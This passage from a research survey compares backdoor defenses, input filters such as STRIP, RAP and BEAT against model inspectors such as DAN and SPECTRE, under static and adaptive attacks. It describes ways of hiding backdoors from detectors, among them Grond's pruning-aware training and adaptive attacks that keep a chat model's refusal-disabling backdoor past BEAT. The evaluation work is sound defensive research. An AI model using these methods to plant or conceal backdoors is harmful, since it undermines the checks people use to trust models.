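| Poisoning rate | Scale-Up (filter) | Spectral Signatures (inspector) |
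|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

The inspector did better at the lowest poisoning rate and the filter did better at the highest. The differences in between were too small to matter. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated considerably for more than half of the defenses. A paper that reported only one poisoning rate could have favored either side, even without using an adaptive attack.

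The choice of attack can have an even larger effect. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a platform for testing backdoors on images and classifies two of its attacks as adaptable to defenses. The first, ABE, trains the model against a discriminator, as Tan and Shokri did. The second, IMC, optimizes the trigger and the model together, which produces a strong backdoor with little change to the model.

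Another version of the paper, *TrojanZoo* (2020), gives results for STRIP and five model inspectors. STRIP's score is the share of triggered inputs it caught when set to flag 5% of clean ones. Each inspector's score is an anomaly measure averaged over ten backdoored models, and a value above 2 suggests a backdoor. Among the inspectors, ABS looks for neurons that push the model strongly toward one label, and TABOR extends Neural Cleanse.

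| Attack | STRIP | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, a fixed patch | 7% | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| ABE | 7% | 2.67 | 2.44 | 8.45 |
| IMC | 99% | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.15 |

Against IMC, STRIP flagged nearly every triggered input, while four of the five inspectors in the table scored below 2. The two inspectors not shown there scored below 2 against every attack. Against ABE, STRIP flagged hardly more triggered inputs than clean ones, and three inspectors scored above 2. A comparison would therefore favor the filter if it used only IMC and the inspectors if it used only ABE.

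Neither result is a matched comparison. ABE hides differences between representations, which neither STRIP nor Neural Cleanse measures, so it is a static attack against both, although it is classified as adaptive. IMC's small change to the model makes a backdoor harder to find by inspection, but nothing in its design weakens the signal STRIP uses. IMC's strong trigger helps STRIP, because it still determines the prediction when STRIP mixes the triggered image with a clean one.

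The two kinds of score also measure different things. The 99% for STRIP is a share of inputs, whereas the 1.66 for Neural Cleanse is an average anomaly score, which can't be used to work out how many of the ten models it would have passed. *TrojanZoo* evaluates each category of defense separately for this reason. It also classes Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures as input filters, because it considers using them on inputs that arrive after training, so its conclusions about "input filtering" cover a different set of filters from this comparison.

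### DAN against three text filters

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) directly compared its own model inspector, DAN, with the input filters ONION, STRIP and RAP. DAN is a model inspector because its evidence comes from the model's activations, but it judges one input at a time, as the filters do, so the same measure works for all four. Two of the paper's five authors had also worked on RAP. This Chen is not the one behind Activation Clustering.

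1. The defender runs a small set of clean texts through the suspect model and records their representations at each layer.
2. For each layer, the defender computes the average representation of each class and the covariance, which describes how representations vary around these averages.
3. When a new input *x* arrives, DAN measures how far it lies from the nearest class average in every layer.
4. DAN rescales each layer's distance by the mean and standard deviation for clean texts, takes the largest, and flags the input if this exceeds a threshold.

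The distance in step 3 is the Mahalanobis distance,

*M*ᵢ(*x*) = minⱼ (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢⱼ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢⱼ)

where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the representation in layer *i*, *c*ᵢⱼ is the average for class *j*, and Σᵢ is the covariance. Dividing by the covariance has the same purpose as SPECTRE's whitening.

DAN needs several layers because different backdoors are detectable in different layers. In one attack on BERT, the distance in the sixth layer distinguished triggered from clean inputs with an AUC of 0.99, but the distance in the last layer was barely better than chance, at 0.52. Across four attacks on SST-2, DAN let through an average of 69.55% of triggered inputs when Chen and colleagues restricted it to the last layer, and 0.77% when it used all twelve.

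These percentages are false acceptance rates, the share of successfully triggered inputs that a defense accepts as clean. Before any defense, every main attack on SST-2 had an ASR of 100%, so the rate equals the ASR after defense if rejecting an input stops the attack. Chen and colleagues set every defense to reject 5% of clean validation texts. In testing, DAN rejected slightly more, about 6% on SST-2 compared with 5% for RAP, but the difference is too small to explain DAN's lead.

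The main tests used six static attacks. One inserted a fixed sentence, and the other five inserted one or two rare words but used different training methods to plant the backdoor. The table gives the average false acceptance rates.

| Dataset | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.40% | 39.53% | 9.31% | 0.51% |
| IMDB | 27.20% | 25.09% | 13.62% | 3.12% |
| Offensive tweets | 36.52% | 67.69% | 18.58% | 9.47% |

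The filters did better in some tests. The RIPPLES attack uses two rare trigger words and a training method meant to preserve the backdoor after the victim fine-tunes the model. Against this attack, STRIP stopped all triggered inputs on IMDB, while DAN let through 11.22%. On the tweets, RAP stopped all of them and DAN let through 2.13%.

RAP did much worse after the victim fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean SST-2 data. Its average false acceptance rate was then 21.56% if the attacker had planted the backdoor with IMDB reviews and 79.06% if the attacker had used Yelp reviews. DAN's rate was at most 0.01% in both cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakens the backdoor, so that triggered inputs become nearly as sensitive to RAP's added word as clean ones.

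The RAP and DAN papers report very different results for RAP against the same attack. In the RAP paper, Yang and colleagues planted a RIPPLES backdoor with Yelp reviews and fine-tuned the model on IMDB, and RAP let through 0.62% of triggered inputs. In the DAN paper, the backdoor was also planted with Yelp reviews, but the model was fine-tuned on SST-2, and RAP let through 100% of triggered inputs even though it was allowed a false alarm rate of 5% instead of 1%. Changing the dataset can therefore affect the result as much as changing the attacker.

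### The adaptive attack on DAN

Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, but they adapted it only to DAN. The attacker controls the training and adds a second term to the loss,

*L* = *L*(class) + α Σᵢ ‖*f*ᵢ(poisoned) − *f*ᵢ(clean)‖

where the clean samples are ones that truly belong to the target class. The second term pulls poisoned samples toward these clean ones in every layer, and its weight α was 250. The idea came from attacks on image models. In its original form, the attack changed only the last layer, and it failed against DAN because the earlier layers still gave the poison away.

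Chen and colleagues added the term to three of the six attacks and tested the modified attacks against all four defenses, using BERT on SST-2. The table gives the false acceptance rates.

| Attack | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 97.99% | 17.43% | 0.61% | 0.00% |
| Rare word, adapted to DAN | 83.22% | 17.76% | 98.74% | 1.48% |
| Sentence | 91.89% | 100.00% | 43.60% | 0.27% |
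| Sentence, adapted to DAN | 79.69% | 100.00% | 98.75% | 10.16% |
| Embedding only | 99.63% | 16.23% | 5.58% | 0.00% |
| Embedding only, adapted to DAN | 97.44% | 19.56% | 73.00% | 0.00% |

DAN's largest adaptation gap is about 10 points, for the sentence trigger. The attack did far more damage to RAP, although it wasn't designed to evade RAP. This is probably because when poisoned inputs resemble clean ones inside the model, adding RAP's word also changes the model's output in a similar way for both.

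This comparison formally favors the filters, since only DAN faced an attack adapted to it, but DAN still had the lowest rate in all six rows. Adaptive attacks on the filters couldn't have changed that ranking, because they could only have worsened the filters' worst results, which were already close to the maximum. Across the paper's experiments, at least one attack got 100% of triggered inputs past STRIP, another got 100% past ONION, and another got 100% past RAP. The ranking therefore depends mainly on whether a better attack on DAN exists.

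An attack that minimized DAN's actual score might well do better. The term that Chen and colleagues added to their attack minimizes the sum of ordinary distances across layers, whereas DAN uses the largest distance after adjusting for covariance. An attacker can make the sum small and still leave one layer conspicuous. In their results, the overall distances fell considerably, but the poisoned samples stayed far from the clean ones in certain layers. They conclude that it is difficult to hide a backdoor in all layers at once. That may be true, but they didn't try an attack on DAN's actual score, which would concentrate on whichever layer stood out most at each step of training.

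A static sentence trigger got 44.92% of triggered inputs past DAN on DeBERTa, a newer text model than BERT, while the adaptive attack got 10.16% past it on BERT. The paper tested the adaptive attack only on BERT, so the 10.16% can't serve as an upper limit for other models.

The attacks are also limited to triggers that insert words or sentences. Chen and colleagues cite the syntactic and style triggers that defeat ONION but didn't test them. This matters little for ONION, because the sentence trigger already gets past it, but it means the comparison doesn't show how well RAP and DAN detect such triggers. A Bible-style review differs from ordinary reviews throughout, so it might be easier for DAN to detect than an inserted word, or it might resemble the unusual but clean text that every dataset contains.

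### Filter results from text, inspector results from images

Much of the evidence on how filters perform under adaptive attack comes from text, while much of the evidence on activation inspectors comes from images. The two best-documented cases in the earlier sections are the tests of ONION against a syntactic trigger and SPECTRE against Adaptive-Blend.

| | ONION | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sentences from movie reviews | Small photographs |
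| Share of training data altered | 20% | 0.6% |
| Action of the defense | Deletes words from each input | Deletes training samples before retraining |
| ASR after defense, static attack | 40.30% | 5.7% |
| ASR after defense, adaptive attack | 98.02% | 69.0% |

The last row supports a conclusion about each defense separately, but its 29-point gap in favor of inspectors doesn't establish which is better. The attackers had very different amounts of poison, the models did different tasks, and ONION protects a finished model while SPECTRE cleans a training set. ONION is also an early and simple filter, whereas SPECTRE was the strongest of the four activation inspectors against the static attacks on CIFAR-10.

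Of the 160 defenses that Abad and colleagues sort by kind of data, 140 work with only one kind. Images are the most common, and text has received more attention since 2022. The mismatch between kinds of data is smaller for weight inspection and trigger search, which researchers have tested against adaptive attackers on language models, as the previous section described.

Even within text, a filter's score depends heavily on the dataset. With a rare word as the trigger, STRIP let through 97.99% of triggered inputs on SST-2, 10.82% on IMDB and 3.75% on the tweets. Since its results vary this much across three sets of English text, a result for STRIP on photographs is weak evidence of how it would do on reviews.

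DAN, an activation inspector for text, has faced at least one adaptive attack, and its results look much better than those for image inspectors. Tan and Shokri's attack, which hides triggered representations in image models, kept an ASR of at least 74.3% after Spectral Signatures or Activation Clustering. The attack on DAN had the same aim and similar control over training, but DAN missed at most 10.16% of triggered inputs.

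There are two plausible explanations. Hiding a trigger word inside a language model may be harder than hiding a patch inside an image model, since the word has to enter as a distinct token and then spread through the layers. Or DAN may be a better inspector because it reads every layer, while the two older methods read only one. DAN's poor results with a single layer make the second explanation more likely, though they come from static attacks. Running the same adaptive attack against a single-layer version of DAN, and against an image-model inspector that reads every layer, would help distinguish between the explanations.

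## Whether an attack adapted to one defense is visible to the other

An owner doesn't have to choose between a filter and an inspector. Running both helps most if an attack that hides from one is easy for the other to detect. The attacker has to commit to a single attack *a*, and as long as the two defenses don't interfere with each other,

ASR(both, *a*) ≤ min( ASR(*F*, *a*), ASR(*I*, *a*) )

where *F* is the filter and *I* the inspector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack keeps an ASR of 90% after the filter and 10% after the inspector, and another attack does the reverse. Each defense looks weak alone, but together they leave at most 10% of either attack. The attacker then needs a compromise. An attack that kept 60% against each defense could keep as much as 60% against both. The value of combining defenses therefore depends on whether such compromises exist.

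### Footprints in the input, the features and the parameters

The broadest evidence comes from Tajalli and colleagues, who measured ten attacks on four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette). Nine attacks ran at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%. The tenth, DFBA, edits a trained model and needs no training data. All 76 configurations used the ResNet18 architecture.

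They used 16 metrics. Ten compare an image with and without the trigger, for instance by the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. Three measure how well triggered and clean samples separate inside the model. The other three look for suspicious channels, which are units that respond to one pattern anywhere in an image. One of these, TAC, is the average change in a channel's activation when the trigger *t* is added:

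TAC(*k*) = average over clean images *x* of ‖*f*ₖ(*x* ⊕ *t*) − *f*ₖ(*x*)‖

Another metric, UCLC, is an upper limit on how much a channel can amplify its input. It requires only the weights, whereas every other metric requires clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned samples. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not compute most of these metrics, so a defense may miss the evidence even when an attack leaves a large footprint.

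Tajalli and colleagues then ranked the configurations by each metric and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation. The correlation is +1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows correlations averaged over all pairs of metrics from two spaces. The intervals apply to the pooled figures, which treat the four datasets as one.

| Spaces compared | Within each dataset | Pooled | 95% interval |
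|---|---|---|---|
| Input and features | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input and parameters | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Features and parameters | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

How much a trigger changes the image barely correlates with how well its poison separates in the features. Triggers that change the image less have a weak tendency to leave more conspicuous channels in the parameters, but the interval includes zero because 76 configurations of ten attacks amount to far fewer than 76 independent observations. The only clearly established correlation is the positive one between feature and parameter footprints. Attacks with small feature footprints tend to have small parameter footprints too, so two inspectors that examine different parts of a model may well miss the same attacks.

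The next table gives each attack's average footprint as a percentile within its dataset, where 0 is the smallest and 1 the largest.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Faint picture | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Fewer color levels | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
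| Adaptive-Patch | Several patches | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive-Blend | Faint picture | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Optimized pattern | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Optimized pattern | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack had the smallest footprint in all three spaces. Grond came closest, with a worst percentile of 0.42, compared with 0.57 for the next best attack, Adaptive-Patch.

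Ranking the ten attacks by these averages gives a correlation of about −0.75 between the input and parameter rankings, stronger than the published −0.28. Noise in individual metrics pulls the average correlation over pairs of metrics toward zero. For example, when Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with new random seeds, the UCLC rankings were nearly unrelated across runs. The trade-off among these attacks may therefore be stronger than the published figure suggests, although ten attacks are a small sample.

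### Why a faint trigger can need a stronger response

Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that the trade-off arises because the model has to respond more strongly to a trigger that barely changes the image. Their results on CIFAR-10 fit this conjecture. They tested four defenses that prune suspicious channels, and the average ASR afterwards was 2.6% for WaNet and 7.4% for BppAttack, which both use triggers that are hard to see. It was 33.9% for BadNets and 39.7% for Blend, which use visible triggers. The four attacks came in the same order under five defenses that fine-tune the model.

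The trade-off is only a tendency. DFST changes the image a great deal and still has one of the largest feature footprints, so a conspicuous trigger doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hard to spot in the model.

### A weak trigger in training and a strong one in service

Adaptive-Blend evades activation inspectors partly by using a weaker trigger in the training data than at test time. On CIFAR-10, the training trigger changes an image by an ℓ₂ distance of 2.63 and the test trigger by 4.97, compared with 4.92 for plain Blend's trigger. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, these changes are about 5% of the full brightness range in training and 9% at test time. For Adaptive-Patch, the distance rises from 2.06 in training to 6.77 at test time, more than twice the 2.84 of the BadNets patch. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that patches may be easier to see. They also trace the idea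 of a weaker training trigger to a 2017 attack that used it to get past people inspecting the data.

An owner who searches the training set is therefore looking for a faint trigger, while a filter on the deployed model receives the full one. The full trigger may still be hard for a filter to detect, because a filter doesn't necessarily respond to how much an image has changed. Xu and colleagues tested Scale-Up and IBD-PSC, which makes a similar check but scales the model's parameters instead of the image. Scale-Up had an AUC of 0.87 for Blend and 0.76 for Adaptive-Blend, and IBD-PSC had 1.00 and 0.87. Adaptive-Blend, which was adapted to activation inspectors, was thus also harder for both of these defenses to detect, even though its test trigger was about as strong as Blend's. The two attacks used different pictures, which may account for some of the difference.

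Other methods can find poison that clustering misses. One, called CT, trains a model on both the suspect data and clean images with random labels. The random labels destroy what the model learns about ordinary images but not about the trigger, so samples whose given labels it still predicts are suspicious. CT found 494 of 500 Adaptive-Patch samples at 1% poisoning. At 0.3%, the rate for which Qi and colleagues designed the attack, it found only 86 of 150 and wrongly flagged 3,825 clean images.

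### Failed backdoors have small footprints

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch originally reached 76.5% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10, but Tajalli and colleagues got very uneven results when they ran the attacks again.

| Dataset | Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% poison | Adaptive-Blend, 5% | Adaptive-Patch, 0.3% | Adaptive-Patch, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 53.9% | 92.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 90.6% | 3.0% | 66.7% |
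| Tiny-ImageNet | 81.6% | 96.4% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Imagenette | 54.4% | 94.9% | 0.6% | 20.2% |

Adaptive-Patch reached an ASR of 60% in only two of its eight configurations. It works in the setting it was designed for and mostly fails elsewhere. Random variation between training runs is not the main cause. Tajalli and colleagues trained it 14 more times on CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poisoning rate, and the weakest run still reached 71.5%. A shortage of poisoned images can't be the whole explanation either, because CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10.

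Results also depend on how the attack is implemented. Xu and colleagues used the same dataset, network design and 5% rate, and reported an ASR of 99.7% for Adaptive-Blend and 100% for Adaptive-Patch. The two teams got very different results even though they share two members. The attack has many settings, and the proportion of triggered images that kept their correct labels may have differed.

These failed attacks leave smaller footprints, because a model that ignores the trigger processes a triggered image much like any other. On Imagenette, lowering BppAttack's poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% reduced its ASR from 73.6% to 1.0%. The measured distance between triggered and clean representations fell from 1.34 to 0.04, and TAC fell from 59.2 to 0.39. A study that reported these footprints without attack success would make the failed backdoor look far stealthier than the working one.

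Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the 15 configurations whose ASR was below 60%. BppAttack still had the smallest input footprint, Adaptive-Patch the smallest feature footprint and Grond the smallest parameter footprint. The pooled correlation between input and parameters became slightly more negative, at −0.32, so failed backdoors did not create the trade-off. The correlation between features and parameters fell from +0.35 to +0.29, which suggests that the failed backdoors had inflated it a little.

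Making a backdoor less detectable inside the model also lowers its attack success rate (ASR). BppAttack and DFBA had the smallest input footprints and ASRs near 100%, but the models with the smallest feature and parameter footprints all had lower ASRs. The smallest feature footprint belonged to an Adaptive-Patch model with an ASR of 41.6%.

### Grond, an attack designed for several spaces

Xu and colleagues designed Grond to leave little trace in any of the three spaces. The attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim.

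1. The attacker trains a separate clean model and uses it to compute one faint pattern that pushes almost any image toward the target label. On CIFAR-10 the pattern changes no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255.
2. The attacker adds the pattern to some training images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.
3. After each pass over the training data, the attacker calculates UCLC for every channel. If a channel's value is more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer, the attacker replaces its weights with the layer's average weights.

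Step 3 applies a defense during training by repeatedly removing the channels that a pruning defense would target, so the backdoor spreads over many ordinary ones. The trigger also relies on features that the model already associates with the target class, which may be why a faint pattern doesn't need conspicuous channels. The procedure doesn't act directly on the separation between triggered and clean representations. Xu and colleagues expected a small feature footprint to follow from the other two, which is consistent with the positive correlation in the later study.

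At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Grond had an attack success rate of 98.0%. Its success rate averaged 91.7% after four pruning defenses and 93.4% after five fine-tuning defenses. Each of the 12 other attacks failed against at least one of those nine defenses. Among model inspectors, Neural Cleanse and TABOR each flagged five of 20 Grond models, and FeatureRE flagged none. Among input filters, Scale-Up caught 24.4% of triggered inputs while flagging 17.7% of clean ones, and IBD-PSC caught no triggered inputs.

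Grond is thus the best available evidence that one attack can get past both kinds of defense. Xu and colleagues adapted it only to pruning by UCLC and similar measures, not to Scale-Up or Neural Cleanse, so an attack tuned against those as well might do better still. They also tested the defenses one at a time, so the results don't show how a combination would perform.

One result suggests that Grond's triggered inputs are not hidden. At 1% poisoning, IBD-PSC had an AUC of only 0.06. This is far below chance, so IBD-PSC separated triggered inputs from clean ones very well but in the wrong direction, rating the triggered inputs as more normal. A defender who also flagged inputs that looked too normal could have caught most of them, at least until the attacker adapted to that rule.

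Grond has other weaknesses. On DenseNet121, another network design, its ASR fell to between 17% and 24% after the fine-tuning defense FT-SAM. In the study by Tajalli and colleagues, its ASR reached 60% in five of eight configurations and was 1.8% in the worst. Its input footprint is only slightly below the median in the later measurements, although Abad and colleagues, citing the paper that introduced Grond, describe it as stealthy in all spaces.

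Two papers present attacks designed to make the change to the weights itself undetectable. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports high attack success against every defense it tested, but says its undetectability property covers only the change to the weights, not the trigger in the input. The attacker can make the trigger fainter, but this weakens the attack somewhat. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) tests its attack against "input-space, feature-space, and joint detection strategies". All three detectors reconstruct a trigger from the model, so they are inspectors, not input filters.

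### What the ten defenses add

Tajalli and colleagues also checked whether footprints predict which attacks evade ten existing defenses on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. A defense will appear to work against an attack that starts with a low ASR, whatever the attack's footprint, so they first removed the effects of the dataset and the initial ASR statistically. They then correlated the remaining variation in each footprint metric with the remaining variation in each defense's result.

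The associations mostly matched how each defense works. Input metrics were most closely associated with results for defenses that reconstruct a trigger, feature metrics with results for defenses that detect poisoned samples, and parameter metrics with results for pruning and repair. No metric predicted the results of all ten defenses. This pattern supports the idea that defenses exploit particular footprints, but it doesn't show that shrinking a footprint would cause an attack to evade the matching defense.

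The study provides less evidence about input filters than its three spaces suggest. The defenses labeled "input-oriented" are Neural Cleanse, TABOR and BAN, which all inspect the model. STRIP is the only input filter among the ten defenses. It measures how firmly the trigger controls the prediction rather than how much the trigger changes the image, so BppAttack's small input footprint is no reason to expect it to evade STRIP. The trade-off between input and parameter footprints is at best indirect evidence of a trade-off between evading filters and evading inspectors.

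The results also apply mainly to convolutional networks. Feature rankings on a second convolutional network, VGG16, agreed well with those on ResNet18 (a Kendall correlation of 0.73, on a scale like Spearman's). The correlation was only 0.35 for a vision transformer, partly because some attacks failed on it. UCLC and TAC are defined for convolutional channels, so the study has no parameter measurements for transformers, the architecture that current language models use.

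### Evidence from text

No text study has measured footprints in all three spaces, but You and Lowd provide a partial substitute. They tested existing triggers and their own subtler, single-attribute versions against human readers and CUBE, a model inspector that clusters training texts by their representations and discards suspicious clusters. The table gives results for SST-2 at 5% poisoning, with the original trigger first and the subtler version second.

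| Original trigger | Escaped human readers | ASR before CUBE | ASR after CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic template | 37.9% → 64.3% | 80.6% → 99.8% | 22.0% → 32.0% |
| Bible style | 36.4% → 45.0% | 99.6% → 99.7% | 6.0% → 43.5% |
| Tweet style | 54.3% → 64.3% | 95.9% → 97.3% | 0.0% → 38.9% |
| Inserted sentence | 22.1% → 72.1% | 95.7% → 72.0% | 95.2% → 26.0% |

The first three rows show no trade-off, because the subtler trigger did better against both people and the inspector. The inserted sentence shows the opposite pattern, since people noticed the original most easily but CUBE hardly affected it. Readers missed a fifth original, a plain paraphrase with no particular style, 93.6% of the time, but its ASR was only 10.9%, so it is another backdoor that looks stealthy but failed.

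According to You and Lowd, ONION, RAP and STRIP did not mitigate these attacks at all, but CUBE reduced the success of all four subtler versions by more than half. Adding an inspector to a filter would have helped in those cases. But none of the attacks was adapted to CUBE, and an attacker who expected CUBE might choose the original inserted sentence.

CUBE's success also depends on which representations it clusters. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested it on the generative model Vicuna-7B with the WebQA question set. CUBE misclassified many clean samples as poisoned, while the paper's own method, GraCeFul, clearly separated clean from poisoned samples using a different representation of the same data. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses CUBE to find poisoned texts, including those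 with syntactic triggers, but doesn't measure how many CUBE finds.

DAN also caught text poison that passed filters, but the attack adapted to DAN evaded RAP much better than it evaded DAN. Like Adaptive-Blend against Scale-Up, it became harder for a filter to detect even though its designers were targeting an inspector. An owner who adds a filter in case an attack evades the inspector can't assume that the two will fail on different attacks.

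## What has to be equal for a comparison to be fair

A fair comparison should give both attackers the same limits and use the same model and data, because some defenses fail on a task before anyone adapts an attack to them. Qiu and colleagues backdoored four large image networks on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, using a small white shape as a trigger that Neural Cleanse should find easily. Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight cases. An adaptive attack would have appeared to work in the other seven, so a comparison also needs a static attack on the same task as a baseline.

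Even when the task is the same, attackers can differ in what they know about the defense, what they can access, how much effort they spend and how much attack success they require.

### Knowledge of the defense

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, show how much depends on what the attacker knows. Their input filter, BEAT, protects chat models against backdoors that switch off the refusal of harmful requests. The defender picks a harmful request *p*, the probe, which the model reliably refuses. When an input *x* arrives, BEAT attaches it to the probe, samples the first ten tokens of several answers, and compares them with the answers to the probe alone. It flags the input if

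D( *M*(*p*), *M*(*p* + *x*) ) > ε

where *M* stands for the sampled answers, D for the distance between two sets of answers and ε for a threshold. The model still refuses the probe if the input is clean but tends to comply if the input carries the trigger.

BEAT had an AUC of 0.998 against a static attack. An attacker who knew how BEAT worked trained the model to begin its triggered answers with a standard refusal, and the AUC fell to 0.474. Another attacker, who knew the probe itself, trained the model to keep refusing it, and the AUC was 0.426. Both adaptive attacks left BEAT slightly worse than chance.

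Yi and colleagues call the second attacker unrealistic because the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. Kerckhoffs' principle allows such a small, replaceable secret, but it assumes the attacker knows the design, which includes the number of sampled tokens. When Yi and colleagues raised that number from 10 to 50, the AUC recovered to 0.961. This is a score against a static attack, because the attacker had prepared for 10. An attacker who knew about the change could try a longer refusal.

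In a fair comparison, each attacker knows everything about the defense they face except its replaceable secrets. Equal knowledge usually leads to different attacks. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), attackers weaken SCAn by reducing the separation between representations, and STRIP by changing the entropy of predictions on triggered inputs. TeCo, which checks whether predictions stay consistent as an image is corrupted, requires another adaptation. Running the same "adaptive attack" against all three would give at least two of them an easier test.

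### Access to data, training or weights

An attacker who controls training can do everything a data contributor can, and more, so the highest ASR they can achieve is at least as high. If the filter faces the stronger attacker and the inspector the weaker one, the difference in their scores includes the effect of the extra access. Research on latent separation has studied both kinds of attacker, so quoting a result without stating the attacker's access can mislead in either direction.

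Abad and colleagues describe a range of threat models, from an attacker who trains and publishes a model to one who can only plant objects that somebody else may photograph for a training set. Their experiments don't follow a single threat model, because each defense has its own assumptions. This lets every defense run as intended, but it makes the scores harder to compare.

Two defenses can be compared fairly only if both can operate under the access given to the attacker. If the attacker edits the weights of a finished model, there may be no poisoned training data for SPECTRE to search. A filter can still run on that model, but its score and SPECTRE's would come from different situations.

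### Effort

A comparison is one-sided if one attacker tries hard to break a defense and the other makes only a weak attempt, even if both have the same knowledge and access. Two recent papers on defending AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, address this by limiting the number of attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker up to 10 rounds to refine an attack against each defense, without reusing what worked against another. One of the attacks in *APEX* (2026) is limited to four rounds, and each defense then faces the version optimized against it.

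An equal number of rounds doesn't guarantee equal effort. In the web agent benchmark, some defenses give the attacker an explanation of their decisions, while others reveal only what the agent said and did. With backdoors, rounds can also differ in computing time. One round against a filter may mean rewording a trigger and querying an existing model, whereas one round against an inspector may mean training a new model. The inspector's attacker then uses far more computing time for the same number of rounds, or gets far fewer rounds in the same computing time. Researchers have to choose a unit and report it, and the next section proposes concrete budgets.

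In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set no tight limit on computing resources because they wanted to know whether defenses work, not how hard they are to break. They got past twelve defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety training), with success rates above 90% for most. Two of the defenses had let through as little as 1% of static attacks, but an adaptive attack succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. This design is right for exposing weak defenses, but it gives little basis for ranking them when nearly all fail. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses.

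### Required attack success

Attackers can often hide a backdoor by making it weaker. In another test of BEAT, the attacker added a term to the training objective that kept the backdoored model's outputs on triggered inputs close to those of a clean model. The table shows the results as Yi and colleagues increased the weight of that term.

| Weight of the added term | ASR before defense | AUC of BEAT |
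|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.997 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.987 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.927 |
| 100 | 15% | 0.800 |

BEAT's AUC is lowest against the last attack, but that attack would work only 15% of the time even if every triggered request got past BEAT. An attacker who needs an ASR of at least 50% could use only the first version, which BEAT detects almost perfectly. If the inspector in the same comparison had faced attacks with an ASR of 95%, its lower AUC might make it look better or worse than BEAT for reasons unrelated to either defense.

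Measuring the ASR after defense reduces this problem, because an attacker then gains little from a weak backdoor. Detection rates and AUC need a stated minimum ASR. Yan and colleagues used 70% for two of their three kinds of training in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They argue that once a backdoor works often enough, an attacker will care more about avoiding detection than about raising the ASR further.

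The defenses must also have the same limit on false positives, since a defense that rejects everything reduces the attack success rate to zero. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all defenses are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they flag clean ones.

### Attackers who know only one of the defenses

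One objection to matching attackers is that real attackers don't have equal knowledge of every defense or equal access to it. Suppose a model-sharing site scans every upload with a published inspector, while a company that downloads the models runs a private filter. An attacker can test a model against the inspector as often as they like but may never learn that the filter exists. A comparison that assumes full knowledge of both defenses wouldn't reflect the company's situation and could lead it to choose the worse defense.

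The objection is sound when there is evidence about what attackers know. That evidence can enter the comparison as a number. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker knows about the inspector, and assume that an attacker who doesn't know uses a static attack. The expected ASR after inspection is

*q* · *I*ₐ + (1 − *q*) · *I*ₛ

In the invented example from the first section, the filter leaves 40% against an adaptive attack, and the inspector leaves 5% against a static attack and 60% against an adaptive one. If the attacker certainly knows about the filter and knows about the inspector with probability *q*, the inspector is better when 5 + 55*q* is below 40, or when *q* is below about 64%. The one-sided comparison assumes *q* = 0, which readers may not notice. Stating *q* and varying it shows how much the ranking depends on it.

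Secrecy also tends not to last. Attackers may learn about a private filter through a leak, a job advertisement or repeated queries, and a company can't replace its whole method as easily as BEAT's defender can replace a probe. A low *q* is therefore a weak basis for choosing a defense that will stay in use for years.

### When one defense costs more to evade

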